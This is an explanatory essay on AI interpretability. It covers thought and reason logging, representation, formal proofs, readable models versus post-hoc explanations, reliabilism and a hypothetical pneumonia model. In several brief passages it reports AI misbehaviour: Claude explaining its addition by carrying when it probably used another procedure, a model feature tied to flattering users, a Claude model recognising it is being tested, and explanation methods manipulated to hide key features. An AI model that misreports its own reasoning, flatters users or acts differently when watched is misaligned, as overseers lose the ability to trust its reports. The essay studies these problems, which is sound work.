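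Chalmers challenges researchers to develop thought logging, which means building a system that takes a full description of a model's computation and lists the model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log is impossible, since anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests restricting the log to the most important attitudes or to judgements active at the time. Active judgements would be in a network's activations, while standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be in its weights.

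The proposal adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from those facts. Nobody knows every physical fact about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything a neural network computes. They still lack an agreed theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

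Most existing theories of representation rely on information, use or both. Under the information principle, a state represents what it normally correlates with, while under the use principle, what it represents depends on its effects. Researchers can test for information with probes and for use with interventions. In one study that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play Othello and could read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations for one square from "black" to "white", the network chose moves that suited a white piece there.

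By these standards, there is a good case that Claude represented the sum as ending in 5. The features on its last-digit path satisfy both principles. Geiger, Harding and Icard also require that a state be able to misrepresent. Claude's state meets this condition, because activating the feature for 9 + 9 in place of the one for 6 + 9 made Claude give the wrong year for the journal volume.

Attributing a whole proposition to Claude is harder. If a prompt contained two sums, a log would have to record which one ended in 5. Feng and colleagues found a way to read such connections from a model's activations, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only for kinds of fact they had chosen in advance. The log would also have to record whether Claude believed that a sum was near 92 or was only supposing it. Chalmers notes that most current methods detect states like belief and don't obviously extend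 to goals or probabilities.

Current methods can also make a representation look more general than it is. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when a prompt began with Rome and asked for the name of its tower, the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". It is unclear whether a log should record that this model believed the tower was in Rome. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model flatters the user may reflect a habit of flattery in a model that has no concept of it.

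Some philosophers object that AI systems have no beliefs because they lack minds or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this objection by proposing broader attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. In the same sense, Claude could represent a sum as ending in 5. The objection would matter more if someone wanted to conclude from the log that Claude has a mind.

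Rival mechanisms pose a more serious difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that what an internal state represents depends at least partly on its role in the algorithm. If a complicated mapping lets researchers find a carried 1 in Claude, they could just as easily log the judgement that there is a 1 to carry. They would need to rule out such mappings before trusting the log.

### Reasons

Suppose a perfect log showed Claude judging that the sum was near 92, that it ended in 5, and then that it was 95. We would still not know whether Claude reached the last judgement because of the other two. Chalmers suggests adding reason logging, which would link two attitudes whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming the later one.

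This requires separating two questions that people often ask in the same words. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, points out that someone who asks why a person knows that the Earth orbits the Sun normally wants the person's evidence, not an explanation of gravity. Similarly, "why 95?" can mean "why is 95 the right answer?" or "why did Claude give that answer?" Carrying shows why 95 is right, and would do so even if Claude had guessed. It explains why Claude gave that answer only if carrying helped to produce it. Claude probably gave a reason why 95 is right instead of its reasons for answering 95.

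Not every cause of an answer is a reason for it. When researchers changed Claude's activations, the change caused a new answer, but Claude did not treat it as evidence for anything. A link in Chalmers's log should therefore require more than a causal role. If a state is a reason, changing what it represents should change the answer to one that the new content supports. Replacing 6 + 9 with 9 + 9 in the journal citation met this requirement because the new answer, a year ending in 8, fits the new content. Suppressing "ends in 9" in 36 + 59 gave 91, which has no obvious justification, but this intervention removed content without clearly replacing it.

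If Claude did rely on the two judgements, its reasons were good, because a sum that ends in 5 and is within 4 of 92 has to be 95. This justification is weaker than carrying only because it depends on the estimate being accurate.

### A proof without the route to it

Recent mathematics gives the clearest example of the difference between justifying an answer and explaining how a model reached it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. About 45% came with code for Lean, a proof-checking program, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the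 checking because there are so many steps.

A formal proof is about as strong a reason to accept a theorem as anyone could have. But it doesn't record which ideas the model tried and dropped, whether it adapted a proof it had seen in training, or what made it expect the theorem to be true. The proof checker Lean would accept the same proof from two models even if they had reached it in different ways.

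Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, each with a manuscript, a Lean certificate and a separate walkthrough of the reasoning. The certificate supports the theorem whether or not the walkthrough matches what happened inside the model. To check whether the walkthrough matches, researchers would need the same kinds of evidence as for Claude's explanation about carrying.

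A proof also justifies only the statement that it proves. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. Mathematicians can discover this by comparing the code with the paper. They don't need to know anything about the model to do so, or to find the sign error that led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

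A model's reasoning hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for problems where nobody can check the answer. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, distinguish competence, a fact about behaviour, from understanding, a fact about how a mind is organised. They argue that people care about understanding because they usually see only a little of what someone has done, often under routine conditions. Signs of understanding help them judge whether that person will also succeed when conditions change.

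Queloz and Beckmann also suggest why it may be hard to follow how a model reaches an answer. People have to show others that they understand something and teach it to them, which favours a few simple principles they can put into words, such as the rule for carrying in arithmetic. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't face this pressure, and tends towards what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complex to read.

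### Marr's three levels

These four kinds of fact may not be in competition. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can explain any system that processes information. Biecek and colleagues, who treat the levels as complementary, describe them like this:

- At the computational level, we ask what problem the system solves and why.
- At the algorithmic level, we ask which representations it uses and which procedures it applies to them.
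- At the implementational level, we ask how the system physically carries out the algorithm.

A pocket calculator, Claude and a child with a pencil all solve the same problem when they add 36 and 59. They may use different procedures, and they certainly run on different materials. Explanations at the level of the problem, the procedure or the material can therefore all be true. "Claude adds the two numbers" is compatible with "Claude combines an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit", and both are compatible with a description of the chips that multiply Claude's weights.

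How a model's output depends on its input belongs mostly to Marr's computational level, though Marr also wanted to know why the system should compute that function. Mechanism covers the algorithmic and implementation levels. Content belongs to the algorithmic level, which is partly about representations. Chalmers also thinks that several explanations of the same behaviour can be correct. An algorithmic explanation will often predict a model's behaviour better, while an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals may be easier for people to follow and may show why the model acted as it did.

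Reasons are harder to place. The computational level covers why addition is the right thing to compute, for instance because a user asked for a sum, but it does not explain why Claude settled on 95. To explain that, researchers would have to find steps at the algorithmic level, work out what they represent, and show that Claude's answer depended on them in the way their content supports. Identifying reasons therefore requires evidence of the other three kinds, which may be why researchers can say so little about them with confidence.

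Distinguishing levels also cannot settle a disagreement within one level. Carrying the 1 and combining two paths are both procedures for adding 36 and 59, so at most one can be the full account of how Claude did it. Claude's explanation was a claim about its procedure, and it could be false even though Claude was adding.

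## How accurate an explanation must be, and whether one is needed

An explanation at any one of Marr's levels leaves out what the other levels describe, and any explanation of a large network has to leave out much more. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while a paragraph of text takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. Because of this difference in size, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), any account short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of what such a model does. They add that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, people might not have needed such a large model.

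The main worry about short explanations is that they tend to describe typical cases and leave out unusual ones. Much of a large model's complexity deals with situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the situations where failures are dangerous.

The dilemma is hardest to escape when explaining a whole model. The sentence "Half of this risk came from the electrodes" explains only one of Sybil's outputs, so it could be exactly right while omitting nearly everything about the network. Researchers disagree about how much an explanation can omit or distort and still be useful, and some doubt that people need one.

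### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that any explanation of a black box must be partly wrong. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that copies the black box's predictions. If the copy were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

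A simple model built to copy another model can match its predictions while using different factors. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

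Rudin recommends models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, and disputes that such models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Three rules predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

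Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team improved performance more by reading the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to copies of a whole model, not to every statement about one, because a statement can be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may give too little information to be useful. In one example, a network's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph looked essentially the same, so they showed which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

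The recommendation to use readable models is convincing when a readable model performs as well as the black box, as in the pneumonia study. As of 2018, Rudin had not come across a high-stakes decision that required a black box. But nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so people who want to use a large language model have to rely on imperfect explanations or use it without any.

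### False in detail, like the gas law

The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that scientists learn from false models all the time. The ideal gas law is a standard example:

*PV* = *nRT*

Here *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law assumes that the molecules don't interact, which is false. Physicists can correct for this by adding terms:

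*PV*/(*nRT*) = 1 + *B*(*n*/*V*) + *C*(*n*/*V*)² + …

where *B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, *n*/*V* is small and the extra terms almost vanish. The simple law is then nearly as accurate as the corrected one, and it shows something that the longer formula hides, which is that interactions hardly matter under these conditions.

Fleisher applies this to LIME, a widely used attribution method. To explain why a model *h* rejected a loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with different incomes or debts, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum *g* by minimising

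Σ *w*(*z*) [*h*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *z* runs over the altered copies and *w*(*z*) is larger for copies that are more like the original. A neural network does not compute a weighted sum of this kind, so *g* misdescribes how it works. But *g* is easy to understand, ignores features that barely affect the result, and concentrates on small changes, which are the ones an applicant could make. For Fleisher, these are signs of an idealisation, a deliberate distortion that helps people understand.

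Some idealisations even ignore things that matter. Biologists have used a model with an infinite population and no sexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Both assumptions are false in ways that affect evolution, but they make it easier to see how a bat benefits in the long run from feeding others that will feed it in return.

Fleisher's argument shows that an inaccurate explanation can give understanding, but it doesn't show that LIME's explanations do. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for a way to tell useful idealisations from deceptive ones, and contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later had to drop the assumption.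 It had distorted what people wanted to know, whereas the gas law neglects something that makes little difference to the answer.

Sullivan's test therefore starts with the purpose of an explanation. It then asks whether the kind of idealisation suits that purpose, whether the explanation passes rules that make the standard precise, and whether its users understand its limits. Two of the possible rules are:

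- Map: *g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every input *x*.
- Elimination: *h*(*X* − *Y*) = *h*(*X*), where *X* is the full set of features for one decision and *Y* is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

Under the map rule, an explanation must copy the black box perfectly. In one comparison Sullivan cites, even the best method agreed with the black box only almost 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. The elimination rule is closer to what people want from an explanation, because it requires the method to pick out the features that mattered. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this rule, but other researchers had manipulated LIME and SHAP so that they hid the most important feature, which suggests that neither method can be relied on to meet it.

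An explanation that calls every feature relevant automatically satisfies the elimination rule, so the rule has to be combined with a preference for short lists of features. Removing a feature also means replacing it with something, and the replacement can itself affect the output, as the filler around the aeroplane photographs did.

The same explanation can be a useful idealisation for one person and deceptive for another. Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, but a loan applicant who receives a chart from LIME may not know that the chart is an approximation.

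### Who the explanation is for

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that researchers should aim for understanding rather than explanation in the traditional sense. Philosophers of science have usually required explanations to be true. Otherwise, the false theory that burning things release phlogiston would count as an explanation of fire. Páez thinks that nobody can meet this requirement for the individual decisions of an opaque network, but that an account can provide understanding even if some of it is false. On one view Páez discusses, only the account's central claims have to be true.

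The standard for success then depends on who receives the explanation. A doctor or parole officer will never know as much about a network as its developers, and doesn't need to. Trust varies even more, because it also depends on a person's goals and tolerance for risk. Two people with the same evidence and explanation can reasonably disagree about whether to act on a prediction.

If an explanation may idealise, there must be some way to rule out a falsehood that the recipient happens to like. Páez argues that a good idealisation gives people indirect access to facts they could not otherwise discover. So the explanation must still get some facts about the model right, and someone has to check them.

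In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) try to build such a check into a definition. They define an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. This definition doesn't require the representation to be accurate. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that their unstable employment counted against them, when the model doesn't take employment into account. The applicant understands the statement, and it serves the bank's purpose of avoiding a complaint, so it counts as an explanation.

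A second definition adds the missing condition, accuracy. A model is explainable only if it has an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that achieves its purpose. The bank's story fails because it is inaccurate. But Merry and colleagues also say that a claim is verifiable if there is a method for determining its accuracy that the intended audience accepts as adequate. An audience can accept a bad method. For example, doctors might take a heatmap over the lungs as proof that a network had recognised a disease. On a strict reading, the heatmap isn't such a method because it can't determine whether the claim is accurate, but then the audience's acceptance is not what makes the claim verifiable.

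Separating a claim from its evidence, as they do, is a better safeguard. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, while pharmacologists check the clinical trials. Similarly, a bank could give the applicant a one-sentence explanation in plain language and let an independent auditor test it on the model. The wording would depend on the audience, but the standard of proof would stay the same.

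An accurate explanation can still deceive. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank telling an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less. This is true, but the bank deliberately leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. Sullivan's first step handles this case better than a test of accuracy. If the purpose is to let her contest the decision, the explanation fails because it omits the fact she needs.

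### Is a reliable model enough?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is a useful goal. In *Against Interpretability*, as summarized by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan argues that the term has no clear meaning for algorithms and that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other goals, such as fairness. On this view, they should pursue those goals directly, by whatever method works. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can change the applicant's sex on a sample of applications and see whether the decisions change.

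Krishnan also argues that explaining what caused a network's output does not justify it. Someone who asks why you gave an answer doesn't want to hear which of your neurons fired. This is a good reason not to defend a decision with a circuit diagram, but people also use explanations to find faults. The bank's test works because the bank already suspects discrimination, whereas nobody suspected the electrodes in the Sybil scan. Krishnan concedes that the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

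An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, accepts much of this criticism but still sees a use for the methods. It compares them to an X-ray, which can reveal a broken bone without showing how healthy the patient is overall. An attribution might reveal one kind of fault without making the model understandable. Researchers would have to show that it does so for a specific problem, such as an image model that recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. They should also check first that simpler tools can't find the fault.

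Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, offers a different reason to do without explanations. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. Most people, for example, are justified in believing what they see without knowing how vision works. Durán (2025) extends this to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. An output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it, and the evidence of reliability comes from sources such as formal methods, performance metrics and expert knowledge, so nobody has to look inside the algorithm. Oh and Jin agree for predictions, but not for claims about how a phenomenon works.

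The main difficulty is that people measure a model's reliability on past cases but rely on it for new ones. The COVID-19 networks did much worse on X-rays from new sources. Stefan Buijsman, also at Delft, asks which range of cases a reliabilist should count. Suppose that a model is right for 95% of patients overall, but for only 50% of a small group that makes up 5% of them. It is then right for about 97.4% of everyone else. A doctor treating someone from the small group should care about the 50%, but can't tell from the overall figure that the group exists.

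A reliabilist can correctly reply that the model was never reliable for that group, and that better testing would have shown this. But someone has to decide which groups to test, and an explanation can help with that choice. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that reliability depends on both the system and its users, and that the standard should reflect the ethical stakes. People who act on an output also need their own reasons to think it reliable. Since few users can assess a model themselves, this usually requires institutions that divide the work among specialists.

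### Judging interpretability by its results

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the track record of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its neurons and circuits. In 2021, researchers found an apparently clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but it disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

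Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using those patterns to control the model. This approach may work better, but a researcher who labels a pattern "honesty" can be as mistaken as one who labels a neuron. They overstate the case when they call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". A description of Claude's activations led researchers to the faulty training data behind its Russian answers, although other models could later guess the cause without that description.

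Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a partly similar conclusion in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal researchers can't yet measure directly. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, steering (adding a pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour) worked better than more complex methods.

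On this approach, a method that helps people complete the task doesn't need to give a complete or even a true account of the network. But success on the task may not carry over to the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that broadly supports the change, cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. The tools that read activations, for example, did well at finding planted behaviours but did not help predict the causes of natural ones.

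A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the opposite complaint, that the approach may be too practical. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a field that funds only work with a foreseeable use might miss its most important discoveries. This is a reason to keep some basic research going, but it doesn't help to choose which research to fund.

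### Whether to deploy the pneumonia model

Suppose a hospital is considering using one of the 1990s neural networks to decide which pneumonia patients to send home. The network predicts deaths accurately on held-out patients, but it has probably learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Rudin would reject it, because the additive model is readable and about as accurate. The hospital could use that model once doctors had corrected the asthma term.

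Fleisher and Sullivan could accept an approximate explanation of the network if it were accurate about what the hospital needs to know. A simple copy of the network that ignored asthma might still agree with it for most patients, since most don't have asthma. But the hospital wants to know which patients the network might wrongly send home, so leaving out asthma would be like the error in the nitrogen model. The elimination rule could expose this omission, because deleting asthma from a patient's record might change the network's decision.

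In Páez's view, a doctor at the bedside may need only a warning about asthma, while the developers need to know about every such pattern. Merry and colleagues would point out that a model can be fully explained and still be wrong about the world. For example, "The network treats asthma as protective" could be an accurate, well-tested explanation of a network the hospital should not use.

Krishnan would have the hospital check directly whether the network sends home people who need treatment, and Durán would have it check whether the network is reliable. The hospital could not find out either from the existing test or by running the network silently alongside the doctors, because in both cases the asthmatics would usually have received intensive care. A trial in which the network made the decisions could reveal the fault, but only by putting asthmatics at risk. Durán counts expert knowledge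 as evidence of reliability, so doctors could object before any trial. But they could object to what the network had learned about asthma only if they knew or suspected what that was.

They could find out without studying the network's neurons, which fits the views of both Hendrycks and Hiscott and the DeepMind team. Someone could take a sample of patients, change each of the 46 features in turn and record how the predicted risk changed. A computer could also easily check all 1,035 pairs of features. Doctors would then have to judge which effects made medical sense.

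The positions differ most clearly if the hospital corrects the network and a large trial then finds that fewer patients die when the network helps decide whom to admit. Durán would take that as strong evidence that its predictions are justified, with or without an explanation. Rudin would still prefer the additive model if it did equally well. The choice would matter if treatment changed, for example if a new drug made pneumonia much less dangerous for patients with chronic lung disease. The trial would no longer show how reliable either model was for those patients. Doctors could find and correct the additive model's terms for lung disease, but if they corrected the network, they would have to work out what else the correction had changed.
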